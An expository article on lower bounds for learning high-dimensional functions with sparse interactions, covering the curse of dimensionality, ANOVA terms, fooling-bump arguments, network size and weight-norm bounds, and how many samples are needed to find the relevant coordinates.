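# Lower bounds for learning high-dimensional functions that depend on few coordinates

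## What are sparse interactions, and what is the curse of dimensionality?

A learning problem is high-dimensional when each input consists of many numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the genes of a patient. The learner receives examples, each an input x = (x₁, …, x_d) with a label y, and must produce a function that predicts the labels of new inputs. The number of coordinates, d, is called the ambient dimension. For many broad classes of functions, the number of examples a learner needs grows exponentially with d. Richard Bellman named this growth the curse of dimensionality in 1957.

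Many target functions have more structure than those broad classes assume. A patient's response to a drug might depend on three genes out of twenty thousand, or it might be a sum of many small effects, each involving a pair of genes. A function has sparse interactions if it depends on only s of its d coordinates, or if it is a sum of terms that each depend on at most s coordinates, with s much smaller than d. The coordinates that the function or one of its terms depends on are called the relevant coordinates. A lower bound is a theorem that every learner of a given kind needs at least a certain number of examples to succeed, or that every network needs at least a certain number of units. Whether the bound is exponential, polynomial or logarithmic in d depends a good deal on how sparsity and error are defined.

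### Three kinds of sparsity

The simplest kind of sparse function depends on only a few of its inputs. If the inputs and output are bits, such a function is called a junta. For example, the majority vote of bits 4, 17 and 60 in a string of 100 bits is a junta with d = 100 and s = 3. A sparse parity is also a junta, but written with entries of +1 or −1 instead of bits. It is the product of s of the entries, for instance x₄x₁₇x₆₀. These two examples have the same s but differ in difficulty when the inputs are random. Bit 4 alone agrees with the majority vote three times out of four, so it can be detected by its correlation with the output. The parity is independent of any single entry or pair of entries, and only x₄, x₁₇ and x₆₀ together give information about it.

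Sums of low-order terms are a wider class. The standard definition uses the ANOVA (analysis of variance) decomposition, which splits any finite-variance function f of d independent inputs into a sum of terms f_S, one for each subset S of the coordinates. *Worst-Case Completion of Tensors with Approximately Few ANOVA Terms* (Foucart and Shao, 2026) gives the usual method for computing f_S, which is to average f over every coordinate outside S and then subtract the terms for all smaller subsets of S. The term for the empty set is the mean of f.

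Take f = x₁ + 2x₂x₃, with each input uniform on [0, 1]. The mean is 1/2 + 2 · 1/4 = 1. Averaging over x₂ and x₃ leaves x₁ + 1/2, and subtracting the mean gives f₁ = x₁ − 1/2. The same steps give f₂ = x₂ − 1/2 and f₃ = x₃ − 1/2. For the pair {2, 3}, averaging over x₁ leaves 1/2 + 2x₂x₃, and after subtracting the mean, f₂ and f₃, what remains is

f₂₃ = 2(x₂ − 1/2)(x₃ − 1/2).

The terms for the other two pairs and the triple are zero. The terms are mutually orthogonal, so their variances add. Each single coordinate contributes 1/12 and the pair contributes 1/36, for a total of 5/18. The interaction accounts for a tenth of the variance, although the formula for f seems to consist mostly of interaction. The function depends on all three inputs but has no term of order higher than two.

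Foucart and Shao assume that the terms of order at most s dominate, and they cite numerical integration, chemistry and mathematical finance as fields where this roughly holds. Their count of the free parameters shows how much the assumption simplifies the problem. An arbitrary function of 100 binary inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ values to specify, about 10³⁰. If only terms of order two or less are present, there are 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 parameters. Learning such a function also requires at least 5,051 observed values if the size of the terms is unlimited. With fewer, some nonzero function in the class is zero at every observed point, and the worst-case error is infinite. For d inputs and fixed s, this minimum grows like d^s, which can be large but is not exponential in d.

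In *Position*, Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) define a sparse compositional function of d inputs as a composition of parts that each take at most a small constant number of inputs, with the number of parts at most polynomial in d. It can be drawn as a graph with the inputs at the leaves and the output at the root. In a binary tree, a standard example, each part takes two inputs, and log₂ d levels of parts combine all the inputs into one number. Such a tree can compute the product of all 100 entries of a ±1 vector with 99 multiplications of two numbers each. Yet this product depends on every coordinate, and its only nonzero ANOVA term (for uniformly random entries) has order 100.

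The table compares three functions of 100 entries, each +1 or −1 with equal probability.

| Function | Coordinates it depends on | Highest ANOVA order | Inputs per part, built in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₄x₁₇x₆₀ | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + … + x₉₉x₁₀₀ | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| x₁x₂x₃ … x₁₀₀ | 100 | 100 | 2 |

For fixed s, the classes are nested. A function of s coordinates is a sum with a single term, and a sum of order-s terms is compositional because a circuit can add its polynomially many terms two at a time. Danhofer and colleagues prove that the compositional class contains every function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, by turning the program into a circuit of small gates. Compositional sparsity is therefore a weak assumption, and it should give weaker guarantees than a bound on the number of relevant coordinates.

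### Samples, errors and the best possible learner

The sample complexity n is the number of labelled examples needed to reach a given error. There are two main ways to measure the error of a learned function g against a target f. The average error, or L² error, is the square root of the mean of |g(x) − f(x)|² over the input distribution. An L^p error replaces the square with a p-th power and the square root with a p-th root. The uniform error is the largest value of |g(x) − f(x)| over all inputs.

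A function can have a small average error but a large maximum error, even with one input. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, trained a network on 1,000 samples of log(sin(50x) + 2) + sin(5x). Its mean absolute error was 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19, nearly seventy times as much.

The minimax risk of a class of targets is the error of the best possible learner on the hardest target in the class. Formally, it is the infimum over learners of the supremum over targets f of the error on f, averaged over the data if the data are random. Krieg and Ullrich (2026), in *Approximation of Functions*, make learning easier by using labels without noise and letting the learner choose the sample points. A lower bound in this setting holds for any choice of points and any reconstruction method.

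An application has only one target, but Krieg and Ullrich argue that the hardest target in a class still matters because the class represents what is known about the target beforehand. The worst-case error over the class is then the smallest error that anyone can guarantee. They acknowledge that the right class is often hard to identify. A minimax lower bound also doesn't establish whether hard targets are common or rare, and Berner and colleagues list that question as unresolved for their own bounds.

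Proofs in this area use two measures of how rich a class of functions is. One is the packing number at scale ε, the largest number of functions in the class that are pairwise more than ε apart. A learner with error below ε/2 can tell these functions apart, so the logarithm of the packing number measures how much information the learner needs from the samples.

The Rademacher complexity of a class H measures how well the class can fit pure noise. Given inputs x₁, …, x_n, where each xᵢ is a whole example and not a coordinate, it is the average, over random signs σᵢ = ±1, of the largest value of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) over f in H. A small value limits the gap between training error and true error, but a large value does not by itself give a lower bound for every learning algorithm, as *Nearly Tight Rademacher Bounds for Sparsely Activated Neural Networks* (2026) points out.

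### Networks and the size of their weights

A ReLU network of depth L and width B applies L affine maps in turn, with at most B units in each hidden layer, and replaces negative numbers by zero between one map and the next. With weight matrices W₁, …, W_L and bias vectors b₁, …, b_L, a network of depth three computes

f(x) = W₃ max(0, W₂ max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

where the maximum acts on each entry separately.

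One can limit such a network by counting its parameters or by bounding their size. Counting gives little when the network has more parameters than there are examples, which is the usual situation for large models, and Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, give this as their reason for bounding size instead. The common yardstick is the ell-q norm: raise the absolute value of each entry to the power q, add, and take the q-th root. For q = ∞ the norm is simply the largest absolute entry. For the weight vector w = (3, −4, 12, 0),

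- the ell-1 norm is 3 + 4 + 12 = 19,
- the ell-2 norm is √(9 + 16 + 144) = √169 = 13,
- the ell-∞ norm is 12.

The norm never increases as q grows, so the same cap is strictest for q = 1. The four weights could all equal 12 under an ell-∞ cap of 12, but their absolute values could add up to at most 12 under an ell-1 cap of 12. The difference is large in a wide layer and directly affects some of the lower bounds. Berner and colleagues apply the formula to all the entries of a matrix and use one number c to cap the norm of every weight matrix and bias vector. Huang and colleagues cap the product of the layers' norms by a number K, with q = 2 and a small adjustment for the biases. The product is natural because the effects of the layers multiply, so doubling the weights in each of three layers without biases multiplies the output by eight.

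### Hiding a bump in an empty box

The classical proof of the curse, which does not use networks, takes as its targets all functions on the unit cube [0, 1]^d that are Lipschitz with constant 1 in the maximum norm. This means that |f(x) − f(y)| is at most the largest coordinate difference |xᵢ − yᵢ|, so the functions have no jumps or steep slopes.

Cut each side of the cube into five equal pieces. This divides the cube into 5^d boxes of side 0.2. If a learner has fewer than 5^d samples, at least one box has no sample in its interior. Let z be the centre of that box and define

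h(x) = max(0, 0.1 − maxᵢ |xᵢ − zᵢ|).

The function h is a pyramid-shaped bump with height 0.1 at z. It falls with slope 1 and reaches zero at the walls of the box, so both h and −h belong to the class. Both are zero at every sample, so the learner receives the same list of zeros in either case and must return the same function g. Since h(z) = 0.1 and −h(z) = −0.1, g(z) misses at least one of them by 0.1 or more. A uniform error below 0.1 therefore requires at least 5^d samples, which is 125 for d = 3, 9,765,625 for d = 10, and about 95 trillion for d = 20.

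The bound cannot be improved by much, because a learner with 5^d samples, one at the centre of each box, can predict each box's central value throughout the box and err by at most 0.1.

Choosing each point based on the labels so far doesn't help. As long as every label is zero, an adaptive learner samples a fixed sequence of points, and we can put the bump in a box that contains none of them. Random choices help only a little. If we put the bump in a random box and give it a random sign, a learner with n samples misses it with probability at least 1 − n/5^d, so its expected uniform error is at least 0.1 · (1 − n/5^d). With 5^d/2 samples, this lower bound is still 0.05.

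Krieg and Ullrich call h a fooling function. They say that a family of problems suffers from the curse of dimensionality if, for some fixed error, the required number of samples is at least C(1 + δ)^d for all d, where C and δ are positive constants. The boxes give C = 1 and δ = 4. Much of the literature on lower bounds uses variations of this construction. *Uniform recovery of high-dimensional $C^r$-functions* (2018) uses a smooth bump, shrunk and shifted to fit inside the largest ball that contains no sample. Berner and colleagues build the bump from a ReLU network with bounded weights.

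### Does average error or smoothness remove the curse?

A single bump adds very little to the average error. For d = 10 and uniformly distributed inputs, the L² size of h is about four millionths, while its uniform size is 0.1. This difference does not by itself show that the curse comes from demanding accuracy at every point.

Lipschitz functions suffer from the curse of dimensionality even when error is averaged, because the adversary can put bumps everywhere at once. Krieg and Ullrich use the distance from x to the nearest sample, which is a Lipschitz function of x and is zero at every sample. Cubes of side (1/(2n))^(1/d) centered at the n samples fill at most half of the unit cube, and everywhere else the distance is at least half that side. The average of the function is therefore at least n^(−1/d)/8, so an average error of ε requires at least (1/(8ε))^d samples. For ε = 0.01 and d =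 10, that is about 93 billion. Using average error does make a difference for some smaller classes, such as networks of fixed size, but these classes already exclude functions with bumps in every box.

Smoother targets are easier, up to a point. Write α for the smoothness, roughly the number of derivatives that the target has and that stay bounded. With noisy labels, the minimax risk for the squared average error falls with n at the rate

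n^(−2α/(2α + d)).

Solving for n shows that an average error of ε requires about ε^(−(2α + d)/α) samples, ignoring constants. At ε = 0.1 and α = 1, that is 10⁵ samples for d = 3 and 10¹² for d = 10. Raising the smoothness α to 5 reduces the number for d = 10 to 10⁴. Smoothness has to grow in proportion to d to offset the dimension. *Effective Minkowski Dimension of Deep Nonparametric Regression*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, compares this requirement with the ImageNet collection, which has 1.2 million images of dimension d = 224 × 224 = 50,176. With α = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 10^50,178 samples. Networks do classify such images well, so what they learn cannot be an arbitrary smooth function of the pixels.

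The rate also leaves out constants, which can depend on d. Krieg and Ullrich warn that a class may have an excellent rate, even one that doesn't depend on d, while the error stays above 1/2 until the learner has 2^d samples. An extreme case, from Novak and Woźniakowski, is the class of infinitely differentiable functions whose partial derivatives of every order stay between −1 and 1. Achieving a uniform error below 1 on this class still takes at least 2^(d/2) samples for even d, about 10¹⁵ for d = 100. The proof finds a linear space of dimension 2^(d/2) in which every function with absolute value at most 1 belongs to the class. With fewer samples than dimensions, some function in the space has a maximum absolute value of 1 but is zero at every sample point. Other definitions of "infinitely smooth" do escape the curse, so smoothness can help, but not reliably.

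Structural assumptions are more dependable. If a learner knew which s coordinates mattered, it could ignore the rest, and s would replace d in the rate. With s = 3, α = 1 and ε = 0.1, the estimate would stay at 10⁵ samples whether d is ten or ten thousand. Finding the coordinates takes extra work. For sums of terms that each depend on at most s variables, Krieg and Ullrich report a theorem of Wasilkowski and Woźniakowski showing that the number of samples needed for average error is polynomial in d, even if s grows like log d. A cleverer learning method cannot replace such assumptions. *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025) makes this point about approximation in general: if we know only that the target belongs to a smoothness class subject to the curse, then deep networks, shallow networks and every other method face the same limit.

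### Three obstacles under one name

Writers use "curse of dimensionality" for at least three different failures. The network may be too small to express the target. The data may not determine the target. The training method may fail to find the right weights even when the network can express the target and the data determine it. Danhofer and colleagues treat these as separate questions of approximation, generalization and optimization, respectively.

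If no network of a given size can approximate the target well, more training examples will not help. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (2014) gives a typical upper bound on the number of hidden units needed. For targets known only to be Lipschitz, the bound is exponential in the dimension, but it is no longer exponential when the target depends on only a few linear combinations of the inputs. Because this bound only shows how many units are enough, proving that no smaller network would work takes a separate argument.

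The learner in the hidden bump proof fails because it has too little data. It cannot tell h from −h, even with a network of any size and unlimited computing time. A network can express the bump itself with few units.

The earlier example of the parity x₄x₁₇x₆₀ among 100 random entries also illustrates the third failure. A small network can express a product of three signs. There are 161,700 ways to choose three entries out of 100, and a wrong choice agrees with each label half the time, so after 40 noise-free examples the chance that any wrong choice still fits all of them is below one in a million. Forty examples are therefore almost certainly enough to identify the right triple, but the learner still has to find it. Trying all the triples is easy, but with s = 10 there are about 17 trillion candidates, and whether gradient descent or any other efficient method can avoid searching through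 them is a question about computation.

The usual error analysis leaves out the problem of finding the network. Huang and colleagues bound the excess risk, which is the learned function's expected squared error minus that of the best possible predictor, by the approximation error of the network class plus twice the largest gap between training risk and true risk within the class. The bound applies to the network that minimises the training risk, and assumes that this network has already been found.

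The assumption is a strong one for sparse compositional functions in general. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 theorem of Goldreich and co-authors that if one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all Boolean circuits of a certain polynomial size from examples. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and much of cryptography relies on them. These Boolean circuits are compositionally sparse, and a network of polynomial size can express every one of them. Some subclasses are much easier to learn. For example, gradient descent that trains one layer at a time can learn staircase functions, whose higher-order terms each build on lower-order ones, in polynomial time on a suitable network.

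## How large must a network be to represent such a function?

A network can ignore an input by giving it zero weight. Suppose f depends only on x₄, x₁₇ and x₆₀, and a ReLU network with three inputs approximates it. Adding 97 columns of zeros to the first weight matrix extends that network to 100 inputs without changing its output or its number of nonzero weights.

Conversely, any network on 100 inputs that approximates f with uniform error ε can be reduced to a three-input network by fixing the 97 irrelevant inputs at zero and deleting their columns. The reduced network has no more weights and no larger error. The smallest number of nonzero weights that achieves error ε is therefore the same for d = 3, 100 or a million.

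Some size requirements do grow with d. A dense first layer of B units stores Bd weights even if most of them are zero, and an architecture chosen before the relevant coordinates are known needs connections to all d coordinates. A sum of low-order terms needs a subnetwork for each term, so a sum over pairs of 100 inputs can need up to 4,950 subnetworks. For fixed s, these requirements grow only polynomially in d, and any exponential growth is in s.

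### Counting parameters

Write W for the number of weights and biases. For targets of smoothness α that depend on s coordinates, the worst-case error is at least of order

- W^(−α/s) if the weights must vary continuously with the target,
- W^(−2α/s) if they may jump.

*A general approximation lower bound in Lp norm* (Achour, Foucault and colleagues, 2022) traces the first bound to DeVore, Howard and Micchelli in 1989 and the second to Dmitry Yarotsky in 2017.

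Both proofs can use the bumps from the proof of the curse for samples, but with many bumps at once. We cut the cube [0, 1]^s into m = N^s boxes and place a bump in each. With smoothness α, each bump can have a height of about N^(−α). We multiply the j-th bump by a coefficient a_j between −1 and 1 and call the sum of these scaled bumps h_a.

For the continuous case, it is enough to consider the coefficient lists whose largest absolute entry is exactly 1. They form the surface of an m-dimensional cube, which is topologically a sphere. If a rule assigns W < m weights to each list continuously, the Borsuk–Ulam theorem guarantees that some list a and its opposite −a receive the same weights. (With two bumps and one weight, the surface is the outline of a square, and the theorem reduces to the fact that a continuous function on a loop takes equal values at some pair of opposite points.) The same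 network must then approximate both h_a and −h_a. These differ by twice the bump height at one of the peaks, so the network's error on at least one of them is no smaller than the bump height. Taking m just above W gives a lower bound of order W^(−α/s). Approximation theorists call the smallest worst-case error with W continuously chosen parameters a nonlinear width, which is unrelated to the width B of a layer.

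Continuity is a form of stability because it prevents a tiny change in the target from causing a large jump in the weights. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020), a survey by DeVore, Hanin and Petrova, explains that lower bounds still hold without continuity if the approximating class has a limited VC dimension. The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension of an architecture is the largest number of points for which varying the weights can produce every possible pattern of outputs above and below a threshold.

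Suppose an architecture can approximate every h_a with coefficients ±1 to within an error smaller than the bump height. The network's output then has the same sign as the target at each peak. The architecture can therefore produce all 2^m sign patterns at the m peaks, so its VC dimension is at least m. But the VC dimension of a ReLU network with W weights is at most of order W², so m is at most about W². Yarotsky's *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (2016) uses this argument to show that error ε requires at least on the order of ε^(−s/(2α)) weights.

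For s = 3, α = 1 and ε = 0.01, the continuous bound gives about 10⁶ parameters and the unrestricted bound about 10³, ignoring constants. Networks can reach the smaller number, up to logarithmic factors, but only if they are very deep. A sharper bound says that a network with depth L and W weights has error at least (LW)^(−α/s), again up to logarithms, so a network of depth 10 still needs about 100,000 weights in this example. A network with 1,000 weights needs a depth of around 1,000, which leaves only a handful of weights per layer. Yarotsky's *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks* (2018) describes the technique used in such deep networks as packing a lot of expressiveness into a single weight. The weight's digits store many values of the target, and successive layers read them out.

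A million bumps have 2^1,000,000 sign patterns, so 1,000 weights would need about 1,000 bits each to represent them all. With 32-bit weights, a fixed architecture needs at least 31,250 weights. The unrestricted rate is mathematically correct, but I would not use it to estimate the size of practical networks.

A high VC dimension doesn't guarantee good approximation. *Optimal Approximation Rate of ReLU Networks in terms of Width and Depth* (2021) gives the example of the family of functions cos(ax), which has a single parameter a and a very large VC dimension but approximates general continuous functions badly.

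The argument from sign patterns requires uniform error, because the network must have the right sign at every peak. Achour and colleagues found an argument that works for average error. If every target has a network within ε of it, then targets more than 3ε apart have networks more than ε apart, so there must be at least as many such networks as targets. The logarithm of the packing number of the targets is of order ε^(−s/α). A theorem of Shahar Mendelson bounds the same quantity for the networks by a version of the VC dimension, up to logarithms. The resulting rate matches the one for uniform error up to logarithmic factors, so measuring error on average does not make arbitrary smooth functions easier to represent.

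For some classes, whether a network can approximate every function well depends on how error is measured. Achour and colleagues consider functions from [0, 1]^d to [0, 1] that never decrease when an input increases. For d ≥ 2, no network of threshold units, whatever its size, can bring the worst-case uniform error below 1/2. But enough units can make the L^p error as small as desired, at a rate that depends on p.

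### Bounding the weights instead of counting them

The product bound K measures the size of a network without restricting its width. Jiao, Wang and Yang (2022), in *Approximation bounds for norm constrained neural networks with applications to regression*, measure each layer by its largest row sum, which is the largest sum of the absolute values of the weights and bias entering one unit. They multiply these row sums across layers, counting any hidden layer below 1 as 1, and require the product to be at most K. Extending a network from s inputs to d adds only columns of zeros, which leave every row sum unchanged, so the K needed for a function of s coordinates does not depend on d either.

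For example, a network that computes |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x) needs two hidden units, with incoming weights 1 and −1, and an output unit with two incoming weights of 1. The row sums are 1 and 2, so K = 2 for this network, although the slope of |x| never exceeds 1 in absolute value.

Jiao and colleagues proved a lower bound on the error in terms of K for ReLU networks, and Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis (2025), in *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks*, extended it to other activation functions. For s > 2α, the worst-case uniform error is at least of order

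(K²L)^(−α/(s − 2α)),

however wide the network is. The proof of Maiale and colleagues estimates the number of clearly different networks in two ways, using the values at the m = N^s peaks of a grid of bumps.

The first step is a lower bound on the number of well-separated networks in the class. A standard coding lemma gives at least 2^(m/4) sign patterns, any two of which differ in at least about m/8 places. The corresponding targets are at least half a bump height apart in root mean square over the peaks. If the class contains a network within an eighth of a bump height of each target, then by the triangle inequality it contains at least 2^(m/4) networks that are pairwise at least a quarter of a bump height apart.

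The second estimate is from above, and uses the Rademacher complexity R of the class, its ability to fit random signs at the m peaks. A theorem of Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir gives

R ≤ K √(2(L + 1 + log s)/m).

A Sudakov-type inequality bounds the logarithm of the number of networks that are pairwise δ apart by a quantity of order mR²/δ², up to a logarithmic factor. Substituting the bound on R cancels m and leaves K²L/δ², if we treat log s as a constant. So for a fixed separation δ, the bound on the number of networks does not grow as the grid becomes finer.

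Now set δ to a quarter of the bump height, which is of order N^(−α). The two estimates are compatible only if N^s is at most a constant times K²L · N^(2α), or

N^(s − 2α) ≤ constant · K²L.

If we choose N slightly too large for this inequality, the networks cannot approximate all the targets to within an eighth of a bump height. The error is then at least of order N^(−α), as stated. For ReLU networks, the logarithmic factor in Sudakov's inequality stays bounded. For general activations, the paper's estimates allow it to grow like log N, but the last step absorbs it into a constant, so I would trust the bound only up to a logarithmic factor.

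With s = 3 and α = 1 the exponent is 1, and the error is at least of order 1/(K²L). An error of 0.01 at depth 4 then requires K of about 5. The upper bound of Jiao and colleagues is K^(−α/(s + 1)) for networks that are wide and deep enough, and it needs K = 10⁸ for the same error. With s = 10 the two values are 5 × 10⁷ and 10²². Constants aside, the theory thus shows that the necessary K grows exponentially with s, but leaves its size very uncertain. For s ≤ 2α, for instance three relevant coordinates and two bounded derivatives, this lower bound does not apply at all. (The same Rademacher estimate also limits the number of samples that norm-bounded networks need.)

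### Spectral Barron functions, with and without a cap on the weights

Some functions of all d coordinates are also cheap to represent. A spectral Barron function is a mixture of waves, each of which varies in only one direction. Its norm is

∫ (1 + |ξ|)^α |f̂(ξ)| dξ,

where f̂ is the Fourier transform of f, so the norm adds up the amplitudes of the waves and charges more for higher frequencies. The wave cos(2π(x₁ + … + x₁₀₀)) has a frequency vector of length 10. For α = 1, a target of norm 1 can therefore contain it with an amplitude of about 1/11, even though the wave involves all 100 inputs.

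Ma and Yang (2026), in *Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks*, construct networks with W nonzero weights and a uniform error of order W^(−(1/2 + α/d)), up to logarithms. The depth is of order (log W)², and the weights are bounded by a constant. For d = 100 and α = 1, the exponent is 0.51, so an error of 0.01 requires about 8,300 weights if we ignore logarithms and constants. The constants may depend on d.

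Whether this is the best possible depends on what we assume about the weights. If no weight exceeds c in absolute value, Ma and Yang prove that the average error is at least of order

(WL log(Wc))^(−(1/2 + α/d)).

The cap affects the lower bound only through a logarithm. Since the networks they construct have logarithmic depth and a constant c, the capped bound matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors. Without a cap, their lower bound is (B²L²)^(−(1/2 + α/d)), again up to logarithms, which depends on the width B and depth L instead of the number of nonzero weights W. Their networks are sparse, with B close to W, so for networks of that shape the uncapped bound rules out only errors below about W^(−(1 + 2α/d)). The minimum number of nonzero weights for an error of 0.01 then falls from 8,300 to about 90.

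Very deep networks of fixed width, however, have depth proportional to W, so even the capped bound does not rule out the faster rate. Such networks achieve that rate for ordinary smooth functions, but Ma and Yang leave open whether they also achieve it here.

The number of samples needed is also moderate. Least squares over suitable ReLU networks has a squared error of order n^(−(d + 2α)/(2d + 2α)), and Ma and Yang prove that no learner can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. For d = 100 and α = 1, an average error of 0.01 requires roughly 80 million samples, compared with 10²⁰⁴ under the corresponding formula for arbitrary Lipschitz functions.

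### When all the inputs interact

The product x₁x₂⋯x_d has no irrelevant inputs or low-order terms that a network could exploit. Gonon, Graeber and Jentzen (2023) prove in *The necessity of depth for artificial neural networks* that shallow ReLU networks need exponentially many parameters in d to approximate it uniformly on a cube with side length at least 4, if their weights grow at most polynomially with d. Sufficiently deep networks can achieve error ε with on the order of d³/ε parameters, even if no weight exceeds 1.

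The lower bound comes from the size of the output. On the cube [−2, 2]^d the product reaches 2^d at a corner. A network with P parameters, L affine maps and weights of at most M ≥ 1 multiplies the size of its input by at most PM at each layer, roughly speaking. To reach the corner value with error ε it must satisfy

PM ≥ ((2^d − ε)/(2d))^(1/L).

For d = 100 and weights of at most 1, this gives about 8 × 10¹³ parameters with one hidden layer (L = 2) and about 600 with L = 10.

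The bound restricts only the product of P and M, so it does not rule out a shallow network with enormous weights. It also gives no useful result on the cube [−1, 1]^d, where the product of the inputs never exceeds 1 in absolute value. Nor does the theorem show that parity, the case where every input is exactly +1 or −1, needs depth. For d = 100, a shallow network can compute parity with about 100 hidden units. The product depends only on how many entries are negative, and hence on the sum of the entries, which takes 101 values. The hidden units can form a zigzag function of the sum that alternates between +1 and −1 over those values.

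Grohs, Ibragimov and colleagues (2021), in *Lower bounds for artificial neural network approximations*, had earlier separated deep from shallow networks for other smooth functions, with average error under Gaussian inputs and polynomially bounded weights. Gonon and colleagues remark that this is perhaps unsurprising, because those functions grow exponentially with d. The plain product does too, but Gonon and colleagues also study sin(x₁x₂⋯x_d), which stays between −1 and 1. On a cube of side at least 7, a network with L affine maps needs at least 2^(d/L) parameters to approximate this function, whatever the size of its weights. For d = 100 and L = 2, that is about 10¹⁵ parameters. The proof counts oscillations. Along a suitable line, the sine rises and falls exponentially many times, and a shallow ReLU network, which is piecewise linear, has too few pieces to match it. Deep networks can again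 approximate the function, using on the order of d³/ε² parameters.

### Composition on a tree with 64 inputs

Deep networks can compute a long product by multiplying in pairs. The identity xy = ½((x + y)² − x² − y²) reduces each multiplication to three squares, which a small network can approximate. For 64 inputs, this takes 63 multipliers arranged in a binary tree with six levels. For inputs in [−1, 1], Maiale and colleagues show that each level at most doubles the error from the previous level and adds the error of one multiplier. After six levels, the total error is at most 63 times that of one multiplier.

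The same tree works if each multiplier is replaced by any function g of two inputs that has values in [−1, 1] and changes by no more than the larger change in its inputs. Errors then pass through a part without growing, and each level adds its own approximation error. For a total error of 0.01 over six levels, each part needs an error of 1/600. At the stable rate with s = 2 and α = 1, that takes about 600² = 360,000 parameters per part, or 23 million for all 63. *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Compositionally Sparse Neural Networks* (Galanti, Xu and colleagues, 2023) quotes the classical order ε^(−d/α) for an arbitrary smooth function, which is 10¹²⁸ for 64 inputs at the same total error and α.

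Nagler and Langer (2026), in *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions*, prove more generally that deep networks approximate a composition at the rate of the part that is hardest to approximate. They also allow each part to be defined on a set of low intrinsic dimension, such as a curved surface in a larger space. For a single smooth function on such a set, they show that their networks have optimal size, up to constants, among networks with bounded weights.

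These results count parameters. Huang and colleagues ask instead how large the product K of the layers' ell-2 norms must be, and allow any width above a threshold. Their exponents contain the number of inputs of each part and the number of levels, but not d itself. For a binary tree whose parts have smoothness α = 1, their theorems give

- an approximation error of order K^(−1/(6 log₂ d)),
- an excess risk of order n^(−1/(6 log₂ d + 2)) from n samples.

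The constant in front of the approximation error grows only polynomially with d. With 64 inputs, log₂ d = 6 and the exponents are 1/36 and 1/38, so the rates are very slow. The minimax rate for arbitrary Lipschitz functions of 64 inputs is n^(−2/66) = n^(−1/33), which is faster even though it doesn't use the tree. Ignoring constants, reducing the excess risk to 0.1 would take 10³⁸ samples according to the tree bound and 10³³ according to the general one. The tree bound is faster only when there are more inputs. At d = 128, its exponent is 1/44, compared with 1/65 for the general rate.

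The slow rate comes from the norm-based analysis, since analyses that count parameters get about n^(−1/2) for the same trees, up to logarithms. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their rate is slower than the classical one even for a single level, and that neither their approximation bound nor their estimation bound is known to be sharp. Their results still show that a very wide network can avoid an exponent proportional to d, if someone can find the network that minimises the training error under the norm constraint.

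Rough parts make the rate worse. The theorems use an effective smoothness, which is a part's own smoothness multiplied by that of each later part on the path whose smoothness is below 1. With six levels of smoothness 1/2, the first level has an effective smoothness of 1/64. For example, the square root has smoothness 1/2, and applying it six times gives x^(1/64), which is extremely steep near zero. Limiting each part to two inputs is therefore not enough for a good rate. The parts must also be reasonably smooth, or there must be few levels.

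### Does efficient computation make a function learnable?

Huang and colleagues argue that their results apply broadly because efficiently computable functions are compositionally sparse. Galanti and colleagues called this a conjecture in 2023, and Danhofer and colleagues later proved it. A ReLU network can reproduce the circuit used in that proof gate by gate. For bits a and b, for instance, max(0, a + b − 1) computes "a and b", and 1 − a computes "not a". So a network of polynomial size can represent any function that a program computes in polynomial time.

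But a circuit with a polynomial number of parts may still have many levels. If it follows a program step by step, it can have as many levels as the program has steps. For parts with two inputs and α = 1, the sample bound of Huang and colleagues with ℓ levels is of order n^(−1/(6ℓ + 2)). Solving for n gives (1/ε)^(6ℓ + 2) samples for an excess risk of ε, which is 10⁶⁰² for ε = 0.1 and 100 levels. If the number of levels grows in proportion to d, this is again exponential in d. So the Turing argument and the norm-based theorem together do not prove that every efficiently computable function avoids the curse of dimensionality.

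For Boolean circuits, simple counting gives a much better sample bound. Consider circuits with 100 input bits and 1,000 two-input gates. Each gate computes one of 16 functions of two earlier bits, so it has fewer than 16 · 1,100² possible settings, and there are at most about 2^24,200 circuits. By a standard union bound, 1.7 million random examples are enough to ensure that, with probability at least 99%, every circuit of this size that fits all of them is wrong on at most 1% of new inputs. This bound does not depend on the number of levels in the circuit.

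The calculation also doesn't give a way to find a circuit that fits. Trying 2^24,200 candidates is infeasible, and if one-way functions exist, the theorem of Goldreich and co-authors rules out any efficient method, including gradient training, for circuits in general.

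## How many samples does it take to find the relevant coordinates?

Counting candidates gives lower bounds as well as upper ones. Suppose the target is the product of three entries out of 1,000, each +1 or −1, and the learner knows everything about it except which three. There are

C(1000, 3) = (1000 · 999 · 998)/6 = 166,167,000

possible triples. Each label takes one of two values, so n labels form at most 2^n different sequences, and the learner can give at most 2^n different answers. Since 2²⁷ is about 134 million and 2²⁸ about 268 million, no learner can name every triple correctly from 27 labels. At least 28 are necessary.

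The same argument works for any targets that differ only in their support, the set of s coordinates they depend on. Identifying the support takes at least log₂ C(d, s) labels, which is between s log₂(d/s) and s log₂(ed/s). For s = 3, increasing d from a thousand to a million raises the number of possible supports to about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ and the minimum from 28 labels to 58.

This limit holds however the learner chooses the inputs, because n binary answers can form only 2^n sequences. Guessing doesn't help much either. If the support is chosen uniformly at random, the learner identifies it with probability at most 2^n/C(d, s), which is about 0.6% for d = 1,000, s = 3 and n = 20.

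With random inputs, a learner that tries every triple needs only a few more examples than the lower bound, though it may need a great deal of computing time. By the calculation used earlier for 100 entries, 35 examples bring the expected number of wrong triples that still fit the data below 0.005 for 1,000 coordinates, and 64 examples bring it below 0.01 for a million.

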